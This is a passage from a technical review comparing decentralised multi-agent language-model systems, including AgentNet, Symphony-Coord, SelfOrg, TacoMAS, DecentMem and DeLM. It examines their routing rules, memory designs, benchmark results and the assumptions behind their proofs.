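| Qwen-turbo | API-Bank | 32% | 30% | +2 |

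Of these nine differences, only AgentNet's 17-point lead with Qwen-turbo is large enough to mean much by itself. It is more than three standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. The others are small enough to be chance, but AgentNet was at or near the top every time and none of its rivals was, which counts in its favour.

Even the large lead may not come from passing tasks between agents. Before the BBH test, AgentNet had worked through 627 training questions from the same 20 types of task, so its agents could look up similar problems they had already solved. A single agent with the same memory might have gained just as much. The closest comparison is Synapse, a single-agent method that also relies on worked examples. It came within two questions of AgentNet with DeepSeek-V3 but trailed by 24 with Qwen-turbo.

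The training phase improved AgentNet's results. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised scores from 77.86% to 85% on MATH, from 76% to 86% on BBH, and from 23% to 32% on API-Bank. Each gain amounts to nine or ten problems. But the comparison removes the whole phase, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the memories, the links or the skill estimates.

The API-Bank figure also differs from the one in the main results, where AgentNet scored 29% with the same model and number of agents. Two runs could unremarkably differ by three tasks, but that difference is larger than seven of AgentNet's nine differences from the best alternative. In a signed peer review, *Review of: "AgentNet"*, Skianis (2025) notes that Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether they ran their experiments more than once.

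Yang and colleagues tested AgentNet's routers by replacing some routing decisions with random ones. AgentNet got 82.14% of the BBH training questions and 86% of the test questions right, and beat every randomised version. Choosing at random whether to forward, split or execute a task lowered accuracy more than choosing the next agent at random. This result is plausible for a few agents that share one model, since most of them could probably do the task. The experiment also included a central router, the comparison most relevant to decentralisation, but Yang and colleagues discuss only the random versions.

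They also varied how much the agents differed, with these results on BBH:

| Team | Identical agents | Different skills | Different models | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 86% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 agents | 79% | 86% | 85% | 85% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that diversity hurts small teams and helps larger ones. Their results fit this conclusion, but the largest gap in either row is only seven questions out of 100, and the best diverse team of five did no better than three identical agents. In a separate test, going from three agents to nine, with slightly larger memories, raised training accuracy only from 80.38% to 81.18%, or five more questions out of 627.

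Yang and colleagues claim fault tolerance as one of AgentNet's main advantages, but their preprint reports no experiment in which an agent crashes, stalls or leaves. Skianis points out that AgentNet assumes a reliable environment, in which every agent eventually answers or passes on its task. If an agent accepts a task and then stops responding, the pseudocode has no time limit or other way to recover the task. He also notes that Yang and colleagues did not measure how much private information the agents reveal, and that they assume the agents are honest. Fault tolerance and privacy are reasonable to hope for given the design, but these tests are missing.

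### A router that tries uncertain agents

AgentNet always favours the agent that looks best on current estimates. Yang and colleagues leave for future work how to encourage routers to try others. *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes such encouragement in its routing rule.

Symphony-Coord first asks several planning agents to divide a task. For each piece, a router makes a shortlist of three agents, based on how well their descriptions match the work, their past success and their recent reliability. It then picks the agent with the highest value of

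xᵀθ + β√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The vector x describes a candidate by its match to the task, current load, speed, reputation and availability, plus a constant. θ holds the learned weights for these features, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger when x is unlike the router's past choices, summarised in the matrix A. This method is called LinUCB. If one agent has an expected reward of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05, while another has 0.60 and 0.20, the router picks the second. Whatever the result, it gives the router more data on similar agents, so their bonus shrinks.

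The router learns a single θ for all the agents. It can learn, for example, that reputation predicts success better than speed, but it distinguishes between agents only through their features, especially reputation.

Guan and colleagues show that, with high probability, the LinUCB router's total shortfall while it learns, compared with always choosing the best agent, grows no faster than roughly √T over T choices. The limit on the average shortfall per choice therefore roughly halves each time T quadruples. The proof assumes that rewards depend linearly on the features, that feedback is immediate and that the best agent is always on the shortlist. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that in the working system, feedback arrives only after a vote and the shortlist can leave out the best agent.

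By default, Symphony-Coord runs each piece of work three times and takes the most common answer. The reward for each run includes credit for a valid answer, a bonus for agreeing with the majority, and a penalty for being slow. Without an answer key, two agents that make the same mistake would both earn the bonus, while a third agent with the right answer would not. Guan and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest capping the bonus and adding outside checks.

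They also say that an answer key, where available, can override agreement. But their formula checks only the group's chosen answer against the key, and gives all three agents the same bonus or penalty. If two agents outvote a third that is right, all three are penalised, but the two wrong agents keep their bonus for agreeing. The agent with the right answer still gets the lowest reward, unless the others were much slower.

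Guan and colleagues use the term "decentralised" more carefully than most. They describe their system as "decentralized execution with task-local coordination" and explain that the workers do not negotiate over who does what. One router keeps the statistics, makes the shortlist, assigns the work and applies the updates. Under the definitions used here, that is centralised routing with independent workers. A worker's failure mostly affects the work it was doing, but all of the work depends on the router.

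They tested different parts of the system on 100 medical questions:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 51% |
| Agent picked at random | 52% |
| Learned routing only | 73% |
| Shortlist only, no learning | 74% |
| Shortlist and division into subtasks, no learning | 77% |
| Shortlist and learned routing | 79% |
| All three | 86% |

The paper describes learned routing as the main reason for the improvement, but the shortlist alone did just as well. Adding learning to a system that already had a shortlist gained five points, or nine if the system also divided tasks. Learning helped, but much of the benefit came from matching tasks to the agents' descriptions, which requires no experience.

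Symphony-Coord's main test scores come from a trained system that has stopped learning. In a separate test on a long stream of tasks, a frozen router did worse over time, while one that learned after every ten tasks did nearly as well as one that learned after each task. An operator could therefore collect feedback and check it in small batches before the router learns from it, with little loss of accuracy.

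### Training the models to work together

AgentNet and Symphony-Coord learn where to send work without changing the language models. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the models themselves. Its two agents have fixed roles and work in parallel instead of passing tasks on. Each has its own instructions and history, and the system combines their outputs. In one coding task, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main program that should use it. Each agent has to learn what its partner is likely to do.

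Both receive the same reward for the combined result, which makes it hard to tell which response helped. Liu and colleagues therefore train a critic, an additional model that estimates how much reward is still to come from the current point. After each turn, they calculate

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h).

V(h) is the critic's estimate before the turn, V(h′) is its estimate after, r is any reward received during the turn, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.6 with no immediate reward and no discount, δ is 0.6, and training makes both agents' responses more likely. A negative δ makes them less likely.

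They built two versions: CoLLM-CC, in which one central critic sees both agents' histories, and CoLLM-DC, in which each agent has its own critic that sees only that agent's history. After training, neither version needs its critics, and each agent acts on what it can see. The agents therefore work in a decentralised way in both versions, but only CoLLM-DC also keeps the critics separate. It still uses a common reward, calculated from the agents' combined output.

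The alternative to a critic is to sample many possible conversations and compare their final rewards. That soon becomes expensive. Two agents that each try four responses at every point in a four-turn task would generate 680 responses, compared with eight for a single run-through. For their Minecraft tasks, Liu and colleagues tried only two responses at each point, which still makes 60. These are the average scores over five runs:

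| Task | Central critic | Separate critics | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 95.2% | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| Expanding abstracts | 95.0% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| Writing code | 75.2% | 59.1% | 74.3% |
| Building letters in Minecraft | 68.5% | 44.6% | 50.6% |
| Building a house in Minecraft | 52.7% | 46.8% | 50.9% |

The writing scores are close, and they are weak evidence of the text's quality because they measure the relative length of the two agents' passages, the overlap in their vocabulary and the frequency of linking words. The coding score is the average pass rate on the tests, and the Minecraft scores measure how closely the structure matches the specification.

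On these harder tasks, the central critic did clearly better than separate ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each separate critic seeing only half of the interaction. As the other agent learns, the same history can lead to a different reward, so the critic's estimates keep going out of date, and this problem builds up over several turns. The separate critics did worse even though Liu and colleagues gave them information that a local critic often wouldn't have, namely how much of the task was complete.

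In a follow-up, *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) give each agent a compact running estimate of the parts of the task it can't see and of what its partner will do next. The agent updates this estimate each turn from its observations and the messages it receives. During training, a program checks the estimates against a complete record that includes facts hidden from the agents. Chen, Liu and Amato report improvements over the earlier central-critic method in Minecraft, web search and tool use, especially in tasks with many turns. Training requires even more central information than the earlier method did, but the agents still act without it afterwards.

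Central training conflicts with one of the main reasons for decentralising, which is to keep each party's records separate. If a bank and a publisher each supplied an agent, a central critic would need both agents' histories, so the firms would have to pool their records. They could train on artificial cases instead, but their agents would then learn to work together on tasks that may differ from the real ones.

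## Choosing roles and links during a task

AgentNet's agents start each task with skill estimates and memories from earlier tasks. A group can also start with no division of labour and work one out during the task. The agents then have to find out what the others are doing, and it matters whether they learn this before or after they commit to a role.

### What agents see before they act

Suppose eight copies of the same agent receive the request for a company report, and none has a role yet. Dochkina compared four protocols for groups like this.

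Under the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role and a phase of the work. The others then work in parallel, each knowing its own assignment but unable to see what the rest are producing. The plan prevents duplication if it gives the debt figure to only one agent, but if it leaves out lawsuits, the agents have no chance to notice the gap.

Under Sequential, the agents act one at a time in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then chooses a role or abstains. The fourth agent can see that earlier agents have already covered the revenue and debt figures, so it can look for lawsuits instead.

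In the first round of Broadcast, all the agents announce the role they intend to take. In the second, after reading each other's announcements, they make their final choices simultaneously. If six agents plan to read the accounts and none plans to search the news, they can all see the problem, but too many may switch to the news because they all choose at once.

Under Shared, the agents all choose their roles at the same time. Each agent sees which roles the group took in earlier tasks, but nothing about the current one. Identical agents with the same information are likely to make similar choices, and Dochkina blames the protocol's poor results on duplicated roles.

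| Protocol | What an agent sees | Model calls with 8 agents | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Finished work of earlier agents | 8 | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | Its assignment | 9 | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The others' intentions | 16 | 0.510 |
| Shared | Roles from past tasks | 8 | 0.503 |

The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest of four task levels. Level 3 tasks have several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Level 4 tasks involve conflicting interests and have no single correct answer. A separate language model marked each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it can't fall below 0.25. Sequential scored the equivalent of 11.6 marks out of 16, Coordinator 10.2, and the other two about 8.

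Dochkina repeated the comparison between Sequential and Coordinator with 16 agents and three other models, using 120 tasks per model. These are the scores on level 3 tasks:

| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12.2% |

All three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The replication didn't include Broadcast or Shared, so the evidence against those two comes from one small model.

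The reason Sequential won is less clear. Its agents chose their own roles, but they also read each other's finished work, which Coordinator's agents couldn't do. Unlike the orchestrator in the company-report example, the coordinator also had no step in which to review the results or order a second check. Adding one might have narrowed the gap.

Sequential also used more computation. Dochkina's efficiency figures for DeepSeek imply about 28,000 tokens per task under Coordinator and 47,000 under Sequential. The two make almost the same number of calls, but later agents in a sequence have much more to read. Sequential is slower too, because 16 agents take 16 successive steps, while Coordinator needs only two.

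### Free roles and abstention

A separate test, which comes closer to isolating the effect of free roles, compared groups of eight agents with fixed roles to groups of eight that chose their own. Free choice raised the score from 0.574 to 0.594 (+3.5%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it from 0.574 to 0.519 (−9.6%) with GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation requires a model above some threshold of ability, and that weaker models do better with a rigid structure.

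Results from two models are weak evidence for a threshold. The paper gives no significance test for either difference, and Claude's gain is only a third of a mark out of 16. GLM-5 also did much better under Sequential, where it chose its own roles, than under Coordinator, which assigned them. Seeing finished work therefore probably mattered more than choosing roles. A sequence of agents with assigned roles would have tested this directly.

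Another comparison is even harder to interpret because the two experiments differed in group size and tasks as well as freedom. In groups of 32 with designed topologies and fixed roles, Claude scored 0.689 and DeepSeek 0.978. Dochkina argues that Claude's higher score under Sequential shows that strong models benefit from freedom, but DeepSeek scored lower under Sequential.

The agents rarely kept the same role. Groups of eight produced 5,006 different role names during the experiments. This count may overstate how much their work varied, because a "debt analyst" and a "credit analyst" count as two roles even if they do the same thing.

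Abstention is useful when a task has fewer parts than the group has agents. If seven agents have finished the company report, the eighth can leave it alone instead of padding it. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5 agents. Dochkina treats abstention as a sign that a model can judge its own competence, but also says that models below the threshold abstain too much, which doesn't fit GLM-5's low rate. Abstaining saves only some of the computation, since an agent has to read the earlier work before deciding that it has nothing to add.

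### Larger groups and missing agents

The full study covers eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and about 20,810 configurations. The protocol comparison was smaller than these totals suggest, because about two-thirds of the runs in Dochkina's breakdown come from two experiments on group size, and in the larger of these the agents had fixed roles.

In the other experiment, the agents organised themselves. Quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and the differences between group sizes were not significant (p = 0.61). But these were level 1 tasks, with three to five steps in a single field. The average mark was above 15 out of 16, so larger groups had almost no room to do better. Easy tasks also may not reveal problems that larger groups would have on hard ones. About 45% of the 256 agents were idle, yet the larger groups cost 4.6 times as much.

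Dochkina also tested groups of 32 by removing a random agent, removing a hub, or giving a quarter of the agents a different model. Quality recovered within one iteration each time. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because every agent was linked to every other, so the "hub" had no more links than the rest. The groups also used designed topologies instead of the four protocols. The paper lists a resilience score for each protocol, with Sequential highest at 0.829 and Broadcast lowest at 0.580, but doesn't explain how it measured them. It is therefore unclear what happens if an agent in the middle of a sequence stops responding while the others wait for it.

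The study has one author, and its tasks are synthetic. No one checked the solutions against known answers or had people mark a sample. Dochkina acknowledges that the judge may score longer solutions higher, which could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to what came before. The result was consistent across three models, so Sequential is reasonably likely to beat this Coordinator on similar tasks. But someone outside the group still fixes the agents' order, which determines who can influence whom.

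### Choosing whom to read

Agents can also choose their links. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives four identical agents different facts that they must combine to answer a question. Each agent may read one message or transfer that right to another agent. Most transferred it, which produced a hub that could read what the others knew. When a cap prevented any agent from reading every fact, the groups built relays instead, mostly two-level trees.

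The agents had recreated the orchestrator's position in the graph, but a self-organised group used twice as many tokens as a group with a designed hub, and about as many as 21 independent agents. The agents used the extra tokens negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub.

SelfOrg avoids the negotiation by calculating the links from the agents' answers. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that even a topology designed for one specific question can be wrong, because the same agent may answer it correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. By default, SelfOrg uses four or five agents with fixed roles, such as programmer and mathematician, and works as follows:

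- Each agent answers the question independently.
- A small embedding model converts each answer into a vector of 384 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors.
- SelfOrg estimates each agent's contribution by comparing its vector with the group's average.
- It links each agent to the two others with the most similar answers, if the similarity is at least 0.5. Answers flow from agents with higher contributions to agents with lower ones.
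- The agents answer again, starting with the highest contributor, and each reads the new answers that its links bring in.

SelfOrg then recalculates the contributions and links. After at most three rounds, including the first, it returns the answer closest to an average weighted by the agents' contributions.

The contribution of agent *n* is

ψₙ = cos(rₙ, r_avg),

where rₙ is the vector for its answer, r_avg is the average vector and cos is cosine similarity. This is a shortcut for the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member adds, on average, to every possible subgroup. With ten agents there are 1,024 subgroups, so an exact calculation soon becomes expensive. But Tastan and colleagues also define the value of a subgroup as the similarity between its average answer and the whole group's. Even the exact calculation would therefore measure agreement, not correctness.

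Other methods try to measure what an agent adds to the result. *HiveMind* (2025) calculates Shapley values from the performance of subgroups. It saves model calls by skipping subgroups that couldn't complete the work and reusing results where possible. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model to trace which agents' statements supported the parts of a single run that are valuable under a marking rubric. SelfOrg is simpler because it needs no rubric or judge, but its only evidence is the answers themselves.

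### When the majority is wrong

Suppose four agents look up a company's debt. Three rely on the same newspaper article, which has the wrong figure, and the fourth reads the accounts. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have two numbers instead of 384, with (1, 0) for each wrong answer and (0.6, 0.8) for the correct one. The average is (0.9, 0.2), which gives these contributions:

- Each wrong agent: 0.9 / √0.85 ≈ 0.98
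- The correct agent: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) / √0.85 ≈ 0.76

The similarity between the correct answer and each wrong one is 0.6, which is high enough to link the agents. Since the correct agent has the lowest contribution, it receives answers from two of the wrong agents and sends its own to none. In the next round it reads the newspaper's figure twice, while the other three never see the figure from the accounts. If all four keep their answers, the correct answer's weight in the final average falls from 25% to about 21%, and SelfOrg returns the wrong figure.

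A simple majority vote would also have failed here. SelfOrg makes things somewhat worse by showing the wrong answer to the only agent that was right.

The proof that SelfOrg amplifies correct answers does not cover this case. Tastan and colleagues assume that correct answers closely resemble each other, while wrong answers resemble neither the correct ones nor each other. Under these assumptions, the correct agents get the highest contributions if there are at least two of them. In the example, only one agent is correct and the wrong answers are identical.

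To support the assumption, they ran the small model Qwen-1.5B 100 times on one maths problem. The correct answer came up repeatedly and the wrong answers were scattered. This scatter makes sense for arithmetic slips, which can produce many different numbers, but it is less likely if the agents read the same misleading source or share a misconception from training.

Wrong answers are also more likely to match on multiple-choice questions, because there are few options. If agents answer independently and are right with probability *p*, two of them will agree on the right answer with probability *p*². On a question with four options, they will agree on a wrong answer with probability at least (1 − *p*)²/3, the minimum being reached when errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Below an accuracy of about 37%, two agents that agree are therefore more likely to be wrong than right.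 This is a problem for the method because its main claimed benefit is that it helps weak models.

SelfOrg nevertheless did well in practice. With Qwen-1.5B, it averaged 45.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for a single agent and 37.8% for the best other multi-agent method. With models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, its lead over the best alternative fell to between one and two percentage points. The main results don't include a vote among the same number of independent answers, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the links.

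Tastan and colleagues also mixed four models of similar size but unequal ability. On a set of maths word problems, the mixed group scored 66.1%, compared with 53.9% from picking one of the models at random for each question. But Qwen, the best of the four, scored 76.4% alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* similarly reports that self-organising teams of language models, unlike human teams, fail to match their best member. Similarity to the group's average can't identify an expert who disagrees with everyone else.

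SelfOrg is also only partly decentralised. Each agent's links depend on how its answer compares with the others', but a common process must collect all the answers to calculate the average.

### Changing the agents and the links together

SelfOrg changes the links but not the agents' instructions. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) changes the links in a similar way but also adapts the agents' roles before they start collaborating. *TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the agents and the links repeatedly during one task.

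TacoMAS starts with five agents: a planner, a searcher, a calculator, a verifier and a reflector. After each round of work, a judge model scores every agent's contribution from 0 to 1 and explains the score. A controller model identifies each agent's mistakes and adds advice for the next round to that agent's prompt. The agent's underlying model stays the same.

Every second round, if the answer still isn't good enough, the controller can also change the team's structure by replacing up to two agents and adding or removing up to four links. These changes are limited because an agent's new skills may depend on its existing links. If the verifier has just learnt to check the searcher's sources, removing the link between them would waste that improvement.

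One finance question was whether Workday, a software company, reports a gross or a net retention metric. The first team failed because it kept citing secondary sources. The controller replaced the calculator, which had nothing to calculate, with a researcher. It later replaced the searcher with a second researcher and sent one researcher's evidence directly to the verifier. When the researchers also cited secondary sources, the controller brought in a specialist in company filings, and finally one restricted to official annual and quarterly reports. That agent found the answer in the annual report.

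Xu and colleagues compared TacoMAS with 20 alternatives, using the same small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to run the agents in every system. The fixed team in the table has an orchestrator and does not evolve.

| Benchmark | TacoMAS | Best alternative | Fixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 76.7% | 53.9% (single agent) | 50.0% |
| Searching documents | 74.5% | 68.8% (SelfOrg) | 27.0% |
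| Minecraft crafting | 88.7% | 81.2% (SwarmAgentic) | 56.0% |
| Office tasks | 82.4% | 65.1% (SwarmAgentic) | 38.6% |

TacoMAS beat the best alternative by an average of 13.3 percentage points. SelfOrg came second at searching documents but scored only 37.7% on financial research, well below a single agent, so its gains on short reasoning questions don't carry over to every kind of task.

Part of TacoMAS's lead may come from its controller, which guides the agents throughout the task and is by default Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than the one running them. Xu and colleagues report that evolution also helped with other controllers, so the choice of controller probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

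The judge's role is a more serious concern. TacoMAS stops when the judge scores its answer above a threshold. The appendix's prompt for judging answers includes the question's marking rubric, but the description doesn't make clear whether TacoMAS uses that prompt during a task. If it does, the system can keep trying until it satisfies the same rubric that determines its final score. A fair test would hide the rubric until the system had submitted its answer.

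### Ablations and costs

To test the two speeds, Xu and colleagues varied how often TacoMAS changed its links on the finance questions. Frequent changes made its progress unstable, and fixed links stopped the team from specialising fully. The default schedule worked best. Teams that started with a moderate number of agents also did better than smaller or larger ones.

But structural change can't explain all of the improvement. On at least half of the Minecraft tasks, TacoMAS finished without changing the team. Under the stated schedule, those tasks took at most two rounds. Feedback, a second attempt and the judge's decision to stop must account for much of its success in Minecraft.

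The theory does little to settle the question. It models each agent's ability φ as a weight that changes according to

new φ ∝ old φ × exp(η(c − c̄)),

where c is the agent's contribution score, c̄ is the team's average and η sets the speed of change. Agents with above-average scores gain influence and the others lose it. The working system has no such weight, since it changes abilities by adding text to prompts. Xu and colleagues prove that the system tends to approach a stable, high-performing arrangement, but they assume that each change to the structure is more likely to help than to hurt. That is most of what the proof would need to establish.

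TacoMAS makes more structural updates on harder questions. For finance questions that take an expert at most five minutes, the median was one update and the system scored 91.4%. For those that take at least ten minutes, the median was ten updates and the score was 65.1%. The stated settings allow only five updates, so these runs must have used different settings or counted updates differently.

Each round takes about three model calls per agent, to run it, score it and give it feedback, plus one to score the answer. With five agents, that is about 16 calls, or 160 over ten rounds, not counting structural updates or extra calls for tool use. Xu and colleagues found that SelfOrg's accuracy soon levelled off as the number of calls increased, while TacoMAS's kept rising. They counted all calls equally, although a call to the large controller model costs more than one to an agent.

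Training can reduce the work needed to organise each task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*. It first learns which agents and links are likely to suit a given task and budget. A trained policy then chooses the next agent at each step from the plausible options, with a penalty for using tokens. The paper reports an average improvement of 8.42% over other adaptive methods on six benchmarks, with 43% fewer tokens.

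That policy is a central router, and TacoMAS is centralised too. Its controller sees everything the agents do and makes all the changes to the team. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the controller could become a bottleneck on long tasks. TacoMAS also clears its working memory after each task. This keeps one task's material out of the next, but the controller may have to relearn that a question about a company's finances needs an agent to read the official filings.

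## Private memories and shared workspaces

TacoMAS clears its working memory after each task, but many systems keep theirs. Agents can coordinate through what they store as well as through messages. If the accounts agent saves the debt figure where the writer will look for it, neither has to message the other. *Great Minds Think Alike* describes agents that exchange no messages and instead follow cooperation rules retrieved from a stored memory.

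The company-report team could store its work in three ways:

- In one common memory, which every agent can search. If the accounts agent learns that newspapers often misreport debt, the news agent can use that lesson too.
- In a private memory for each agent, as in AgentNet. The news agent then has to learn the lesson for itself.
- On a shared board, where agents post findings and claim jobs while the task is under way.

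Boards are an old idea from distributed computing. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that even if the links between agents change, the sender still chooses what the receiver reads. With a board, agents can look for what they need, but they will find only what others have posted.

### A private memory with two pools

In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory*, Hao, Long and Zhao (2026) argue that agents learning from the same shared memory will come to behave alike, which defeats the purpose of having several. Their system, DecentMem, gives each agent a private memory and can be added to other multi-agent systems, including AgentNet.

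Each entry in an agent's memory records a situation, what the agent did, why, and how the work continued with other agents. The last item weakens the case for privacy, because a bank's agent working with a publisher's agent would keep a record of what the publisher's agent did.

An agent has one pool of entries from past tasks and another for new approaches to the current task. At each step, its router uses the old entries with probability

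p = w / (w + 1),

where w is the weight of the old pool and the new pool's weight is fixed at 1. If the router picks the old pool, the agent retrieves the entries most similar to its current situation. If it picks the new pool, or if no old entry is similar enough, the agent works out a fresh approach.

After the task, a separate language model scores each stage of the work. If the agent used old entries and the score rose from the previous stage, DecentMem adds 0.5 to w. Otherwise it halves w, with a minimum of 1. If the agent tried something new, the rule is reversed, so an improvement halves w and anything else adds 0.5.

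Suppose w starts at 1, which makes p 50%. Three successes with old entries raise w to 2.5 and p to 71%. One failure then cuts w to 1.25 and p to 56%. Raising p from 50% to 90% would take 16 successes in a row.

DecentMem's definition of success is questionable. If the three stages of a task score 9, 10 and 9 out of 10, the last stage counts as a failure because it scored lower than the one before, even though the work was good. DecentMem also moves every new entry into the old pool at the end of the task, whether or not the approach worked.

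### What the guarantees assume

Hao and colleagues prove that an agent can always reach any feasible strategy, assuming that the router always has some chance of trying something new and that the language model has some chance of proposing each feasible strategy. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions. It sets no limit on how long the agent will take, so a strategy with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step still counts as reachable.

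Their second result concerns the balance between old and new:

R(T) = Σ [r(p\*) − E r(pₜ)] = O(log T)

Here r(p) is the expected reward when the router uses old entries with probability p, p\* is the best value of p, and R(T) is the total shortfall over T decisions. If the result holds, doubling the number of decisions adds only about a constant amount to the shortfall. The proof assumes that r is a smooth curve with a single peak between 0.5 and 1, so it excludes cases where an agent would do best by mostly starting afresh.

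A bigger problem is that the proof's guarantee applies to a router whose adjustments shrink over time, but those of the router that Hao and colleagues tested do not. At p = 0.8, a success moves p to 0.82 and a failure moves it to 0.67, however much experience the agent has. Because p keeps moving instead of settling at p\*, the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

### Results with private memories

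They tested DecentMem with three multi-agent systems and five small models on competition maths, coding, reasoning and simulated household tasks. It had the best average accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations. These are the averages with the model Qwen3-8B, where G-Memory was the best of the centralised alternatives:

| System | No memory | G-Memory | DecentMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen (fixed workflow) | 59.0% | 68.3% | 71.1% |
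| DyLAN (debate) | 52.6% | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| AgentNet (peer routing) | 45.7% | 55.0% | 67.8% |

DecentMem's lead is largest in AgentNet, where coordination is least predictable. Hao and colleagues see this as direct evidence that a common memory makes agents too similar. But they report no measure of how similar the agents became, and they didn't test DecentMem's two pools with shared storage. DecentMem and G-Memory also differ in what they store and how they retrieve it, so the results support DecentMem as a whole more than private memory in particular. The tables also don't give a range across repeated runs.

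On the reasoning questions, DecentMem used 32% to 49% fewer tokens than G-Memory. Hao and colleagues attribute this to each agent searching and updating a smaller store. In their published example, though, G-Memory gives the agent much longer advice than DecentMem does, so some of the saving may come from shorter entries.

They also compared the learned router with fixed rules. With AgentNet and Qwen3-8B, the results were:

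| Routing rule | Reasoning (BBH) | Competition maths (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Always use old entries | 74.3% | 26.7% |
| Always start afresh | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| Half and half | 65.3% | 33.3% |
| Learned balance | 76.2% | 36.7% |

The reasoning questions come in recurring types, and almost all of the gain on them came from reusing old entries. In maths, the learned balance beat constant reuse by six problems out of 60, but beat the half-and-half rule by only two.

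In all twelve comparisons, always starting afresh scores exactly the same as having no memory. "Exploration" in DecentMem therefore seems to mean solving the problem without using memory, and the published prompts fit this reading.

### A shared log and a list of jobs

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system, DeLM, replaces the orchestrator with a log that every agent can read and a list of jobs that any agent can claim. Each agent works on its own copy of the files and submits its own complete solution.

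One task was to fix a bug in a Python maths library. Python writes a one-element tuple (a list-like object) with a trailing comma, as in (x,), but the library left the comma out. One agent changed the code that prints expressions, the obvious place to look, and posted that this had no effect. A second agent read the post, searched elsewhere and found separate code that assembled tuples without using the printing code. The first agent then posted that this separate code lacked the comma. Without the first post, the second agent could easily have spent time trying the same change.

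In DeLM, agents label a finding FACT if observations support it, or FAIL if it reports an approach that didn't work, and include the evidence. Nobody can edit an entry afterwards. Agents can attach files for others to copy, but DeLM won't copy a file over local changes that it can't account for.

The first agent divides the work by reserving one job for itself and listing others for its peers. After that, any agent can add or claim jobs. The first agent to claim a job gets it, and an agent can hold only one unfinished job at a time. No agent is in charge, but the program that runs the list still determines which claim came first.

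A claim covers only the job as described, so two agents can claim the same work under different names. When four agents were designing an optical device, two of them began adjusting the same measurements. One noticed the overlap when it copied a file, then stopped its search and returned to another part of the design.

An agent may also claim a job and never do it. *AECP* (2026) describes this as a recurring failure in CooperBench, a test of cooperation between coding agents. One agent promises a change, and its partner carries on as if the change were in place. DeLM shows whether the owner of a job is still running. If the owner has stopped, other agents can do the job. If it is still running, they should do other work first. If no other work remains, they should wait at most 25 seconds before checking again.

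This reduces the time agents spend waiting. In a task to build the hardware of a games console, four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting, compared with 44% for agents under an orchestrator in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Two DeLM agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 93.3% on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. A single agent scored 81.7% and took twice as long. Mao and colleagues picked tasks that took a single agent at least 15 minutes, because shorter tasks leave little time for coordination to help.

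They then removed parts of DeLM one at a time. Hiding what the other agent was doing slowed the pair most, making it slower than a single agent. But no removal lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points, not even replacing the whole log with direct messages. The log and the claims therefore explain DeLM's speed better than its accuracy. DeLM also gives its agents detailed instructions on checking their work, which may account for some of its accuracy.

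### Actions that need agreement

Posting findings needs little coordination because it only adds information. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) connects this to the CALM theorem from distributed computing, which states that a program can give consistent results without coordination exactly when it never has to retract anything. Two agents can post different findings in either order and leave the same set on the board, but if they both replace the same sentence in a report, the final text depends on the order of their edits.

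*CoAct*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, bases coordination on a similar distinction. Stateless actions, such as a search or a calculation, change nothing outside the agent. Stateful actions modify a shared or externally visible environment, for example by saving a shared file, sending an email or making a payment. CoAct's agents take stateless actions independently and post short messages about what they find. Before a stateful action, they must jointly choose what to do.

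Suppose three such agents are helping a traveller whose flight has been cancelled. One finds a replacement that lands at nine, another finds that the ticket allows one free change, and the third sees a meeting at eight in the traveller's calendar. If two of them run the same search, they waste only a little time and money. But if the first agent books the flight before consulting the others, it uses up the free change on a flight that lands too late. If the agents agree before booking, they can combine the three facts while they can still choose another flight.

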